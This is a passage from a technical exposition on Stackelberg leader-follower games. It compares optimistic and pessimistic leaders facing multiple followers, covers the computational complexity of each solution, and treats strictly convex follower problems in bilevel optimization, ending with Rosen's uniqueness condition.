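After either action, the followers are in equilibrium if they match, since a follower who switches alone gets 0. An optimistic leader compares its better outcome after each action, −4 for action 0 and −2 for action 1, and plays 1. But then both followers prefer the equilibrium that gives them 100 to the one that gives them 1, and if they reach it, the leader gets −200. A pessimistic leader compares its worse outcomes, −6 and −200, and plays 0, so it gets at least −6.

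All four equilibria are strict, since a follower who deviates alone loses at least 1. They therefore remain equilibria if every payoff changes by less than 1/2, and the optimistic value is then still above −2.5 and the pessimistic value below −5.5. Randomising does not help the leader, because both ways of matching remain equilibria whatever probabilities it chooses.

Li and colleagues count only pure equilibria. If the followers can randomise, each leader action also has a mixed equilibrium. In the one after action 1, each follower plays 0 with probability 100/101, and the leader gets about −1.98. This is slightly better than −2, so an optimistic leader would rely on the two followers to randomise for an expected payoff of about 0.99 each, when they could have 100 each.

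In a zero-sum game with one follower, the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal. They differ in this game, even though the leader's payoff is the negative of the two followers' total. The followers choose separately, so they can end up in an equilibrium where each gets 1 even though 100 each is available, and the optimistic leader's plan depends on that outcome.

The outcome in which the leader gets −200 is not subgame perfect. With several followers too, subgame perfect outcomes give the leader a payoff between V_p and V_o, here between −6 and −2 if nobody randomises. The optimist loses 200 because it wrongly predicts the followers' reply to action 1, and a leader who predicted that reply correctly would not have played 1.

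### When commitment itself hurts

With one follower, committing cannot lower the range of the leader's equilibrium payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir show that it can with two, using a team game in which the followers share one payoff and the leader gets its negative. The simple payoffs below are chosen to reproduce the two values in their result, −5/2 and −5/4. The leader plays T or B, and each follower plays left or right. The followers get 5 if both play left against T or both play right against B, and 0 otherwise.

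Suppose first that all three players choose at the same time. Both followers playing left against T is not an equilibrium, because the leader would switch to B and get 0. Both playing right against B fails for the same reason. In one equilibrium everyone randomises evenly. The followers choose independently, so they match half the time, and when they do, the leader has chosen the action that loses 5 half the time. Its expected payoff is therefore −5/4. In the remaining equilibria the leader gets 0. For instance, it plays T and both followers play right, and neither follower can gain by switching alone.

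Now let the leader commit to playing T with a probability p that the followers observe. If both followers play left, they get 5p, and if both play right, they get 5(1 − p). Both outcomes are equilibria for every p. A leader who expects the equilibrium that is worse for it loses the larger of 5p and 5(1 − p). This loss is smallest at p = 1/2, so the pessimistic value is −5/2, twice the loss in the worst equilibrium without commitment.

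The leader loses because it gives up the ability to respond. When everyone chooses at once, the followers must randomise so that the leader can't predict their choices, and they often fail to match. Once the leader has committed, they can settle on left without the risk of it switching to B.

With several followers, the leader's optimistic value is still at least as high as its best payoff without commitment, for the same reason as with one follower. In the team game, both are 0. However, a pessimistic leader that can keep its choice hidden should consider whether to commit at all.

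### What the followers would choose

Coniglio and colleagues use the follower equilibria that are best and worst for the leader to find the tightest range for the leader's payoff that requires no assumption about which equilibrium occurs. They do not assume that the followers could agree on either one. This is a sound use of the two equilibria, but a leader who has to act can often narrow the range, because the followers have preferences among their equilibria.

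If all followers prefer the same equilibrium, they have a reason to aim for it. In the game with −200, that equilibrium is bad for the leader, so the followers' shared preference supports the pessimist's choice, but in other games it can support the optimist's. In another example from Coniglio and colleagues, the leader again plays its second action with probability ρ, the first follower picks a row, and the second picks a column.

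| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | followers 1 − ρ each, leader 0 | followers 2 each, leader 5 + 5ρ |
| Row 2 | followers 1/2 each, leader 1 | followers 1 − ρ each, leader 0 |

Row 1 with column 2 is always an equilibrium. Row 2 with column 1 is also an equilibrium when 1 − ρ ≤ 1/2, or ρ ≥ 1/2. An optimistic leader plays ρ = 1 and expects 10. A pessimistic leader stays just below ρ = 1/2, where its payoff approaches 7.5 but never reaches it, because at ρ = 1/2 the leader's worst equilibrium gives it 1. The pessimistic leader therefore gives up about 2.5 to avoid an equilibrium in which both followers get 1/2 instead of 2. A leader who thinks the followers will find the equilibrium they both prefer should play ρ = 1.

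Followers need some confidence in each other as well as a shared preference. Take a haulier who thinks the other will go south with probability s. Going south costs it 2s + 5(1 − s) on average, and going north costs 5s + (1 − s), so it goes south only if s is above 4/7. The same calculation for the other games shows how much trust the leader's favourite equilibrium requires:

| Game | What the leader wants | Do the followers prefer it? | Confidence each needs in the other |
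|---|---|---|---|
| Hauliers | both go south | no | above 4/7 |
| Game with −200, after action 1 | both play 0 | no | above 100/101 |
| Rows and columns, at ρ = 1 | row 1, column 2 | yes | above 1/5 |

These thresholds also affect whether a leader can bring about an equilibrium by recommending it. A single indifferent follower has no reason either to follow or to ignore a recommendation. In a strict equilibrium, each follower wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs. A city that publishes a traffic plan sending both hauliers south might therefore succeed, since each firm only needs to believe that the other is slightly more likely than not to comply. In the game with −200, a follower would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that its partner will turn down the chance of 100, and a recommendation could hardly create that much trust.

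Communication among the followers tends to help the leader only when their interests agree with the leader's. Followers who talk can settle on any equilibrium, and no one gains by breaking the agreement alone, but they have little reason to choose one that is worse for all of them. In the team game, they can agree on left or right in a short conversation and take 5/2 from the leader. Followers who can't talk may fail to match, and then neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic assumption describes what happens, because both require the followers to reach an equilibrium.

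Optimism is better justified when the leader can commit to something that removes the unwanted equilibrium, as the high northern toll does. In the game with −200, suppose the leader could play 1 and promise to pay the first follower 101 if it plays 0 while the second plays 1. The first follower would then prefer 0 whatever the second did, the second would also play 0, and the leader would get −2 without paying anything. As with side payments to a single follower, the promise must be credible, and the followers must also be unable to bind each other to play 1.

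Sometimes the followers care only about matching each other's actions and are indifferent among the equilibria. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, use such a game to show that both the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions can lead the leader to a bad choice. The leader has three strategies. Under each, two followers have three pure equilibria, all of which give each follower a payoff of 1. Wang and colleagues assume that the followers reach each of the three with equal probability. C is a large number and ε is a small positive number.

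| Leader's strategy | Leader's payoffs in the three equilibria | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 0, −C | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C − ε, C − ε, −ε | 2C/3 − ε |

The optimist chooses strategy 1 because it could yield C, and the pessimist avoids strategy 3 because it risks a loss of ε. Both average 0, while strategy 3 averages about two thirds of C, and C can be arbitrarily large. The example depends on the equal probabilities, but it shows how much a leader can lose by considering only the best or worst case. Li and colleagues likewise advise a leader with information about its followers to use its prediction instead of the worst case.

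### The cost of computing each solution

With one follower, a leader can find both solutions in polynomial time. With several, the difficulty depends on the assumption and on whether the followers can randomise. Coniglio and colleagues set out what is known for finite games in which the leader can randomise:

| Followers | Optimistic, pure replies | Pessimistic, pure replies | Either assumption, mixed replies |
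|---|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Two | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard, and no approximation within a polynomial factor |
| Three or more | polynomial | NP-hard, and no approximation within a polynomial factor | NP-hard, and no approximation within a polynomial factor |

The approximation results show that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader even a 1/p(n) fraction of the best payoff, where n is the size of the game and p is any polynomial.

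If the leader is optimistic and the followers play pure strategies, the method from the previous section still works. For each combination of follower actions, the leader solves a linear program to find the best commitment that makes that combination an equilibrium. With two followers who have ten actions each, the leader solves 100 programs. Each program has nine constraints per follower, one for each alternative action, to ensure that the follower doesn't gain by deviating alone.

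A pessimistic leader also has to know which other combinations are equilibria at the same commitment, and there can be a huge number of possible sets of equilibria. Coniglio and colleagues build a game in which the leader has r actions and different commitments can produce 2^r − 1 different sets of equilibria. They use it to encode a problem known to be hard, finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked.

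Each action of the leader stands for a point in a network, and each point has its own follower equilibrium, which exists when the leader plays that action with at least some small probability. In the equilibrium for a given point, the leader gets 0 if it draws that point, 1 if it draws a point not linked to it, and a heavy penalty if it draws a linked one. A leader who spreads its probability evenly over J points with no links among them gets 1 − 1/J in every equilibrium. If it gives substantial probability to two linked points, there is an equilibrium in which its payoff is negative. For example, in a network of three points where only the second and third are linked, one best strategy is to play the first and second with probability 1/2 each, which gives the leader 1/2. An efficient method for solving the pessimistic leader's problem would therefore also find the largest group of unlinked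 points in any network.

Coniglio and colleagues encode the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true in a game with three followers. If the formula can be made true, some commitment gives the leader a payoff of 1 in every follower equilibrium; otherwise, every commitment leaves an equilibrium in which the leader gets only ε, which can be exponentially small. Even a crude approximation of the leader's best guaranteed payoff would distinguish 1 from ε, and so determine whether the formula can be made true.

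These are worst-case results, so practical methods are still possible. Coniglio and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the pessimistic problem when followers play pure strategies. It computes V_p and, if no commitment attains that value, finds a commitment within any chosen margin of it. For followers who play mixed strategies, *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) reports that general-purpose global solvers come close to the optimum of the optimistic problem even in large games, but gives only a heuristic for the pessimistic one.

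Some games with a special structure are tractable under both assumptions. In a singleton congestion game, each player uses one resource, such as a road, at a cost that depends on how many players use it. The same three researchers proved in separate work that a leader in such a game can efficiently compute either the optimistic or the pessimistic solution if all players can use the same resources and costs never fall as a resource gets busier.

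### Leaders who count on different equilibria

Some games have several leaders, who choose at the same time before the followers respond. In electricity trading, for example, firms in the day-ahead market lead, and those in the real-time market follow. *Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Hu and Fukushima, 2015) distinguishes an optimistic from a pessimistic equilibrium among the leaders, according to how each leader anticipates the followers' responses.

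From here on, players minimise costs. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) describes an optimistic model in which leader i chooses its own decision x_i and a conjecture y_i about which follower equilibrium will occur. The conjecture must belong to E(x), where x now lists the decisions of all the leaders. Different leaders may make different conjectures. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) also notes that the leaders' equilibrium strategies can rest on different expectations about how the followers will respond.

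Suppose the northern and southern depots are in two different towns, there are no tolls, and the hauliers' costs are as before. Each haulier causes noise damage of 5 to the town it settles in, or 1 if the town has built a barrier. A barrier costs 3. The towns decide simultaneously whether to build, and then the hauliers choose depots.

An optimistic town expects both hauliers to go to the other town, so it builds nothing and expects a cost of 0. If both towns reason this way, neither wants to change its decision, and the pair of decisions is an optimistic equilibrium. But the hauliers can't do what both towns expect. If they go north, the northern town pays 10, when it could have paid 5 with a barrier.

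No subgame perfect equilibrium leads to this outcome. In such an equilibrium, both towns face the same rule for how the hauliers respond. If neither town builds, the noise costs the towns 10 in total. In each of the hauliers' equilibria, including the mixed one, one town bears more than 5 of this, and it could limit its cost to 5 by building.

Two pessimistic towns also hold incompatible expectations, since each prepares for both hauliers, but this does less harm. Both build, and each expects to pay 5. The town that gets the hauliers pays 5 and the other pays 3, so neither pays more than it expected. Some subgame perfect equilibria lead to this outcome, for example if the hauliers go north when both towns build, but go to the town without a barrier when only one builds. The southern barrier is wasted, but the southern town has no reason to regret building it.

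The conflict disappears if the leaders want the same thing from the followers. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, study games in which each leader's cost is the sum of a term that depends only on the leaders' decisions and a term h(x, y_i) that also depends on the followers' equilibrium and is the same function for every leader. Their application is a communication network in which each user bears the whole cost of congestion. For any given x, all optimistic leaders hope for an equilibrium that minimises h, so any equilibrium that satisfies one of them satisfies them all.

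Kulkarni and Shanbhag also assume that there is a single function π that changes by the same amount as the first part of a leader's cost whenever that leader changes its own decision. Minimising π(x) + h(x,w) over x and over w in E(x) then gives an equilibrium in which all leaders share the conjecture w. No leader can lower its cost by changing its decision and conjecture, because the same change would lower π + h below its minimum. For pessimistic leaders, the same argument works with the worst w in E(x) in place of the best, provided that the resulting problem has a solution.

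Even when the followers' response is unique, so that optimistic and pessimistic leaders expect the same thing, the leaders may have no equilibrium among themselves. Kulkarni and Shanbhag discuss an example by Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima with two leaders, who choose x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, and one follower, whose only best reply is y = max{0, 1 − x_1 − x_2}. The leaders' costs are x_1/2 + y and −x_2/2 − y. The first leader's best choice is 1 − x_2. The second leader's is 0 if x_1 is below 1/2, 1 if it is above, and either if x_1 = 1/2. An equilibrium would therefore need x_2 to be 0 or 1. If x_2 = 0, the first leader plays 1, and the second then prefers 1. If x_2 = 1, the first leader plays 0, and the second then prefers 0, so there is no equilibrium. *Multi-Leader-Common-Follower Games with Pessimistic Leaders* (2024) likewise finds that games with several pessimistic leaders and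 one follower can lack a solution even if the leaders' payoffs are linear and the follower's reply is unique.

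## One follower with a strictly convex problem

The optimistic and pessimistic assumptions can give different results only if the follower has more than one best reply to some leader decision. Authors who don't want to choose between them often make the follower's cost strictly convex in its own decision, which rules out ties. Som and colleagues call this a standard device but say that many situations do not allow it. With a single follower, it works under fairly mild conditions. From here on, all players minimise costs.

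### Why there cannot be two best replies

Fix the leader's decision x. Suppose the follower chooses from a convex set Y, meaning a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and suppose its cost f(x,y) is strictly convex in y. If y and z were two different best replies, both would cost the follower the same minimum amount v. Their midpoint also lies in Y, and strict convexity gives

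f(x, (y + z)/2) < ½f(x,y) + ½f(x,z) = v

The midpoint would then cost less than the minimum, which is impossible. S(x) therefore has at most one member.

If a best reply m(x) exists for every x, then S(x) = {m(x)} and

L_o(x) = L_p(x) = L(x, m(x))

The selection gap is zero at every x, so the optimistic and pessimistic problems have the same value and the same solutions. The leader's reduced problem is to minimise L(x, m(x)).

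The proof requires no condition on the leader's cost L, and it requires the follower's cost to be strictly convex only in y, for each fixed x. In the duopoly, the follower's cost by² − (a − c − bx)y is strictly convex in y but not jointly convex in x and y, because of the product bxy. The follower's feasible set may also change with x, as long as it is convex for each x.

A unique reply also makes the leader's value stable. On compact sets, a vanishingly small change to the game can make the pessimistic value jump only down and the optimistic value jump only up. Since the optimistic value never exceeds the pessimistic one, neither can jump if the two are equal in the original game, as they are when the reply is unique. Caruso and colleagues add that if the altered games also have unique replies, any limit of the leader's best decisions in those games is a best decision in the original game.

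### When a premise fails

The proof shows that the follower has at most one best reply, but there may be none. For example, if f(x,y) = exp(−y) and the follower may choose any real y, the cost is strictly convex in y but falls towards 0 without reaching it. S(x) is then empty, and neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic assumption gives the leader a meaningful cost. A best reply exists if the follower's cost is continuous in y and the feasible set is non-empty and compact.

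The feasible set must be convex so that the midpoint of any two best replies is feasible. Suppose the follower minimizes f(x,y) = y² over [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2]. Both −1 and 1 are best replies, and their midpoint, 0, would be better but is not allowed. Ties can also occur when decisions must be whole numbers. A follower who must order whole units and minimizes (y − x)² is indifferent between 0 and 1 when x = 1/2. Strict convexity still ensures that only two neighbouring whole numbers can tie, since any whole number strictly between two best replies would give a lower value than both, though the leader's objective may differ greatly between the two.

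Ordinary convexity does not guarantee a unique response either, and the flat part of the cost can be hard to spot when the follower makes several decisions. For example, a firm with two plants may have to deliver a total of x and pay (y_1 + y_2 − x)² for missing it. This cost is strictly convex in the total but does not change when the firm shifts production between plants, so every non-negative split of x is optimal. A town beside the first plant, with cost y_1, may therefore face any cost from 0 to x.

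### Randomising does not supply the curvature

In a finite game the follower chooses among separate actions, which do not form a convex set. Letting it randomise fixes that, because the mixture of two probability distributions is another probability distribution. But if y_j is the probability of action j and c_j(x) is that action's cost, the follower's expected cost is

f(x,y) = Σ_j y_j c_j(x)

which is linear in y. The chord between any two mixed strategies lies on the graph instead of above it, so the condition fails in every finite game where the follower has at least two actions. If two actions tie for the lowest cost, all mixtures of them tie as well.

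The firm can still have a unique best reply. When the inspector inspects with probability 0.11, for example, the firm's only best reply is to comply, because cheating costs it more. But a different commitment can make the two costs equal, and nothing in the form of the game prevents this. The follower's objective can be curved if it depends on more than expected cost, as it does for the risk-averse followers in Sinha's games.

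### Strong convexity and the derivative of the reply

Strict convexity allows the curvature to be arbitrarily weak, while strong convexity sets a minimum. In the definition that Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, use, a function g is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if

g(θy + (1 − θ)z) ≤ θg(y) + (1 − θ)g(z) − ½μθ(1 − θ)‖y − z‖²

for all y and z and every θ between 0 and 1. If g has continuous second derivatives, this means that its Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, has no eigenvalue below μ. The function y² is strongly convex with μ = 2. The function exp(−y) is not strongly convex for any μ, because its second derivative tends to 0. On a closed, non-empty convex set in Euclidean space, a continuous strongly convex cost always has a minimum, since it grows at least quadratically with distance from its lowest point. Strong convexity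 therefore gives exactly one reply even if the follower's choices are unbounded.

It also shows how the reply responds to the leader. Suppose no constraint binds at m(x), so that the follower's cost has zero slope there:

∇_y f(x, m(x)) = 0

This holds for every x, so the left-hand side does not change as x changes. Differentiating it by the chain rule gives

∇²_yx f + ∇²_yy f · m′(x) = 0

m′(x) = −[∇²_yy f]⁻¹ ∇²_yx f

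with all second derivatives taken at (x, m(x)). The inverse exists because strong convexity keeps every eigenvalue of ∇²_yy f at μ or above. In the duopoly, ∇²_yy f = 2b and ∇²_yx f = b, so the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes. Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, prove the formula and a bound on how fast the reply can move: if the mixed derivatives never exceed C in size, m changes by at most C/μ per unit of x.

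The leader can now compute the slope of its reduced problem:

∇_x L + m′(x)ᵀ∇_y L

The first term is the direct effect of x, and the second is the effect through the follower's reply. In the numerical duopoly, L(x,y) = x(x + y − 8). At x = 4 and y = 2, the direct effect is 2 and the effect through the reply is −½ · 4 = −2. The two effects cancel because x = 4 is the leader's best output.

### Why machine learning algorithms assume it

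In machine learning the follower is often a training run. In Ghadimi and Wang's example of tuning a model, the leader sets the weight λ on the training error relative to a penalty on the model's parameters, and the follower chooses the parameters that minimise the weighted sum. The leader wants those parameters to predict well on separate validation data. If the training error is convex, a strongly convex penalty makes the training problem strongly convex.

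Ghadimi and Wang's algorithm takes some gradient steps on the follower's cost to get an approximate reply, puts it into the formula for the leader's slope, and moves x one step downhill. Strong convexity ensures that there is a single reply to approximate, that gradient steps approach it quickly, and that the matrix in the formula has an inverse. The error in the computed slope is then at most a constant times the distance between the approximate reply and the true one. They used this to derive what they believed were the first bounds on the number of steps an iterative method of this kind needs. Many later algorithms rely on the same theorem, according to Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*.

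Wu and colleagues also show what goes wrong when the follower's cost is only strictly convex. Let f(x,y) = y⁴/4 − y sin x. The only best reply is the cube root of sin x, but the second derivative in y, 3y², is zero at y = 0, so the formula for m′ fails at x = 0. The reply also changes very fast near there, moving from 0 to about 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001. The leader's reduced cost has an infinite slope at 0 if L(x,y) = y, but it is sin x, which is smooth, if L(x,y) = y³.

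Wu and colleagues build a gradient method for cases like the smooth one, where the leader's cost is flat enough in y to offset the follower's weak curvature. Their bound on the number of derivative evaluations needed to reduce the average slope to ε grows like 1/ε⁴ under strong convexity, ignoring logarithmic factors, but like 1/ε¹⁴ when the follower's cost has quartic growth, as in the example. They don't know whether the second bound can be improved, and the user has to know in advance how fast the follower's cost grows.

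These algorithms can fail on a strongly convex cost if μ is tiny. Chen and colleagues construct a follower whose q decisions form a chain. Its cost is a strictly convex quadratic that pulls the first decision towards 1/√q and each later one towards its neighbour. The leader's cost depends only on the second half of the chain, and its reduced problem is to minimise (x + 1)²/2. A gradient method that starts with every variable at 0 reaches at most one new link per step. If q is twice the number of steps it will take on the follower's problem, it never reaches the second half, so it stays at x = 0 although the best decision is −1. The reply is unique and its derivative exists throughout, but the smallest curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/q². Users therefore need a μ that is not too small compared with the other constants, which a proof of uniqueness doesn't guarantee.

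Binding constraints cause a separate difficulty. Let f(x,y) = (y − x)² with y ≥ 0. This cost is strongly convex in y, and the reply m(x) = max(0, x) has a kink at x = 0. If L(x,y) = 2y − x, the leader's reduced cost is |x|, so the leader's best decision is at the kink. The formula for m′ holds for x > 0, where the constraint is slack. For x < 0, the constraint binds and the reply stays at 0. At x = 0, the constraint binds with a zero multiplier, so strict complementary slackness fails.

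Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, study how restrictive it is to rule out such failures by assumption. They prove that after a small random change to the follower's cost and constraints, the condition holds at almost every x with probability one. But for some problems, no small change makes it hold at every x. In the example, the constraint binds at x = −1 and is slack at x = 1, so a small change to the follower's problem can move the point where it switches but can't remove it. They add that the derivative formulas become numerically unreliable throughout a neighbourhood of each such point, so a method can have numerical problems without reaching the point itself.

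### Other ways to close the gap

Strict convexity is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. In the duopoly, when the leader's output is 4, the follower's cost is y² − 4y up to y = 6, where the price reaches zero, and 2y after that. The slope drops from 8 to 2 at y = 6, so the cost isn't even convex over the follower's whole range. It still has a single minimum at y = 2, because it decreases up to that point and increases after it. The midpoint argument requires only that the cost at every point between two different points be lower than the higher of the costs at those two points, a weaker property called strict quasiconvexity.

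A linear problem can also have a unique solution. Suppose a driver pays 3 on a free road and 2 + x on a toll road, where x is the toll. The driver's cost is linear in the share of trips on each road, and the best reply is unique unless x = 1, when the roads cost the same. This exception matters if the leader collects the toll, because a toll of 1 maximizes the leader's revenue if the driver then takes the toll road. Lagos and Prokopyev observe that in bilevel linear programs, where both players' problems are linear, the reply set is generally not a singleton.

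Ties are also harmless if they leave the leader's cost unchanged. The firm with two plants has many best replies, but they all have the same total, so a regulator who cares only about the total has no selection problem. The town beside the first plant does have one, because the best replies split that total differently between the plants. More generally, if the follower's cost is strictly convex in some linear combination of its decisions, such as a total, then by the midpoint argument all best replies share the same value of that combination.

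Machine learning researchers often want the optimistic leader's objective, L_o, to be differentiable, a property that is easy to confuse with a zero gap. Large neural networks can fit their training data equally well with many different parameters, so the follower has a surface of best replies. *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under conditions that make this surface smooth and connected, L_o is still continuously differentiable near x if the leader has only one favourite reply at each nearby decision. The paper's formula for the slope replaces the inverse of the follower's Hessian with a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in the directions where the follower's cost has curvature.

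This helps an optimistic leader but doesn't close the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values. Suppose the follower minimizes (y_1² + y_2² − 1)² over y_1 and y_2, so that every point on the unit circle is optimal, and the leader minimizes L(x,y) = x² + (1 + x)y_1 over x between −3/4 and 1. Among the follower's optimal replies, (−1, 0) is always best for the leader and (1, 0) is always worst. L_o(x) = x² − x − 1 and L_p(x) = x² + x + 1 are both smooth, but the optimist chooses x = 1/2, where L_o = −5/4, while the pessimist chooses x = −1/2, where L_p = 3/4.

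### Uniqueness at the optimistic solution is enough

The optimistic and pessimistic values are equal if the follower has only one best reply to some optimistic solution x_o, even if its best replies to other decisions are not unique. The gap at x_o is then zero, and V_p is at most V_o plus that gap, so V_p equals V_o and x_o is also a pessimistic solution.

Suppose the public buyer in the duopoly steps in only if the leader makes 1 unit or less. The follower is then indifferent at those outputs, but even the reply that is best for the leader leaves it with a cost of at least −7. At an output of 4, the ordinary market applies, the follower's only best reply is 2, and the leader's cost is −8, so optimistic and pessimistic leaders both make 4 units.

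A leader can first solve the optimistic problem, which is usually easier, and then examine the follower's problem only at the resulting decision x_o. If f(x_o,y) is convex in y and its Hessian at the computed reply has only positive eigenvalues, the reply is unique. If there were another best reply, every point on the segment between the two would be optimal, so f(x_o,y) would be constant along that segment, which the positive eigenvalues rule out.

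This check often fails in finite games where the leader randomises, because the optimal commitment there usually leaves the follower indifferent. The leader's best decision also leaves the follower indifferent in the shop and toll road examples.

Uniqueness at the pessimistic solution proves much less, because the optimistic value can still be lower. Suppose the leader minimizes an objective that equals 2 under a safe decision, where the follower has one best reply, and either 1 or 4 under a risky decision, where the follower has two. The pessimistic leader chooses the safe decision, but the optimistic leader chooses the risky one and expects 1. The game on the interval from −2 to 2 has the same structure. Since pessimistic leaders tend to avoid decisions with a large gap between the best and worst replies, a unique reply at their solution may only mean that they have avoided the ties.

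### What the leader still has to solve

When the follower's reply is unique, each leader decision has a single cost, but finding the best decision can still be hard. Take the follower with m(x) = max(0, x) again, and let L(x,y) = (x + 1)² − 6y. Both players' costs are convex, and the follower's is strongly convex in y. The reduced cost is (x + 1)² for x ≤ 0 and x² − 4x + 1 for x > 0. It has a local minimum of 0 at x = −1, a local maximum at x = 0, and a global minimum of −3 at x = 2. A leader who starts at x = −1/2 and moves downhill ends at x = −1 and misses the better decision. The reduced problem can also have several global solutions, which give the leader the same cost but may give the follower different costs.

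With many variables, the leader's problem can be NP-hard even when the leader's is linear and the follower's is strongly convex. Suppose the leader chooses numbers x_i between 0 and 1, subject to linear constraints, and the follower chooses y_i ≥ 0 to minimise the sum of (y_i − 2x_i + 1)². The unique reply is y_i = max(0, 2x_i − 1), so x_i − y_i equals the smaller of x_i and 1 − x_i. This is zero when x_i is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the leader's cost includes a large enough multiple of every x_i − y_i, the leader will choose only zeros and ones whenever the constraints allow it. The leader is then solving a 0–1 integer program, which is NP-hard in general. Lagos and Prokopyev note that bilevel linear programs, where replies are often not unique, are strongly NP-hard, so removing the ties does not remove the computational difficulty.

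Strong convexity prevents some of the worst behaviour. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that smooth bilevel problems without constraints are as hard as minimising an arbitrary lower semicontinuous function, which can jump and take infinite values. They conclude that some regularity in the follower's problem is necessary. If the follower's cost is strongly convex with bounded mixed second derivatives, and no constraint binds, then the follower's reply changes at a bounded rate. The leader's reduced cost is therefore continuous whenever L is, but it can still have many local minima.

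## Several followers with strictly convex problems

With one follower, a strictly convex cost gives the follower a single best reply, so optimistic and pessimistic leaders make the same choice. With several followers, strict convexity still gives each of them a single best reply to what the others do, but the followers can have more than one equilibrium. A unique equilibrium also requires a limit on how strongly the followers affect one another.

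### Two firms that influence each other

Suppose two firms each decide how far to raise or cut investment from its usual level. Firm i chooses y_i between −1 and 1, and a government leads by setting a subsidy x between 0 and 2. The firms' costs are

f_i(x,y) = ½y_i² − a·y_i·y_j − x·y_i

where y_j is the other firm's choice and a is a fixed number. If a is positive, investing is more attractive to a firm when the other invests too. The second derivative of f_i in y_i is 1, so each firm's cost is strongly convex in its own decision whatever the value of a. Firm i's only best reply is a·y_j + x, or the nearer end of the interval if that number falls outside it.

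Without a subsidy, the number of equilibria depends on a. If a lies strictly between −1 and 1, the only equilibrium is (0,0). If a = 1, each firm wants to copy the other exactly, so every pair (t,t) with t between −1 and 1 is an equilibrium. If a = 2, each firm wants to do twice what the other does, and the only equilibria are (−1,−1), (0,0) and (1,1).

The government wants investment but dislikes paying for it, with cost L(x,y) = x² − y_1 − y_2. At a = 2 it faces the following equilibria:

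| Subsidy | Equilibria | L_o(x) | L_p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | (−1,−1), (−x,−x), (1,1) | x² − 2 | x² + 2 |
| x = 1 | (−1,−1), (1,1) | −1 | 3 |
| x > 1 | (1,1) | x² − 2 | x² − 2 |

An optimistic government pays no subsidy and expects a cost of −2, but its cost is 2 if both firms cut investment instead. A pessimistic government sets the subsidy x just above 1, because the equilibrium (−1,−1) disappears only when x exceeds 1. Its cost approaches −1 as x falls toward 1 but never reaches it. So V_o = −2 and V_p = −1, and the pessimistic problem has no solution, even though each firm always has a unique best reply.

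As with the hauliers' toll, a tiny subsidy does not help a pessimistic government, because (−1,−1) is a strict equilibrium. With no subsidy, each firm's cost is −3/2 at both (−1,−1) and (1,1), and any subsidy x > 0 makes both firms prefer (1,1). A government with some confidence that the firms will choose the equilibrium they both prefer could therefore settle for a small subsidy.

When a = ½, the firms have exactly one equilibrium for each x. Each firm invests 2x when x ≤ ½ and 1 when x > ½. The government's cost is x² − 4x when x ≤ ½ and x² − 2 when x > ½, so the optimist and the pessimist both choose x = ½, with a cost of −1.75.

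The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values grows once a passes 1. For a between 0 and 1, both governments choose x = 1 − a and have a cost of (1 − a)² − 2. For a between 1 and 3, the optimistic value stays at −2 while the pessimistic value is (a − 1)² − 2. From a = 3 on, no permitted subsidy removes the bad equilibrium, so the pessimistic government pays no subsidy and its cost is 2.

### Rosen's condition

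The best-known guarantee of a unique equilibrium comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen worked with payoffs. In terms of costs, take the gradient of each follower's cost in its own decision, multiply it by a positive weight r_i, and stack the results into one vector:

g_r(y) = (r_1∇_1f_1(x,y), …, r_n∇_nf_n(x,y))

The game is diagonally strictly convex if, for some choice of positive weights,

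(g_r(y) − g_r(z))·(y − z) > 0

for all distinct y and z. When this holds with every weight equal to 1, the followers' game is strictly monotone. Rosen's theorem is that a diagonally strictly convex game has at most one equilibrium, provided that each follower i chooses from its own fixed convex set Y_i.

To prove it, suppose y and z are two different equilibria. At y, follower i could switch to z_i, since z_i also lies in Y_i. Because Y_i is convex, it could also move a small step in that direction. Neither move lowers its cost, so the slope in that direction is not negative:

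∇_if_i(x,y)·(z_i − y_i) ≥ 0

The same reasoning at z gives ∇_if_i(x,z)·(y_i − z_i) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

(∇_if_i(x,y) − ∇_if_i(x,z))·(y_i − z_i) ≤ 0

Multiplying by r_i and summing over the followers gives (g_r(y) − g_r(z))·(y − z) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition. Rosen also proved that an equilibrium exists if the followers' sets are compact and their costs are continuous and convex in their own decisions.

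*Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Bongarti and Hintermüller, 2025) extends the uniqueness proof to games in which a player chooses a function, such as a flow of gas over time.

Rosen's condition includes strict convexity of each follower's cost. If y and z differ only in follower i's decision, the inequality says that the slope of f_i rises as y_i rises, which makes f_i strictly convex in y_i. The converse fails, as the two firms show. Writing d = y − z, their game with equal weights gives

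(g(y) − g(z))·d = ½(1 − a)(d_1 + d_2)² + ½(1 + a)(d_1 − d_2)²

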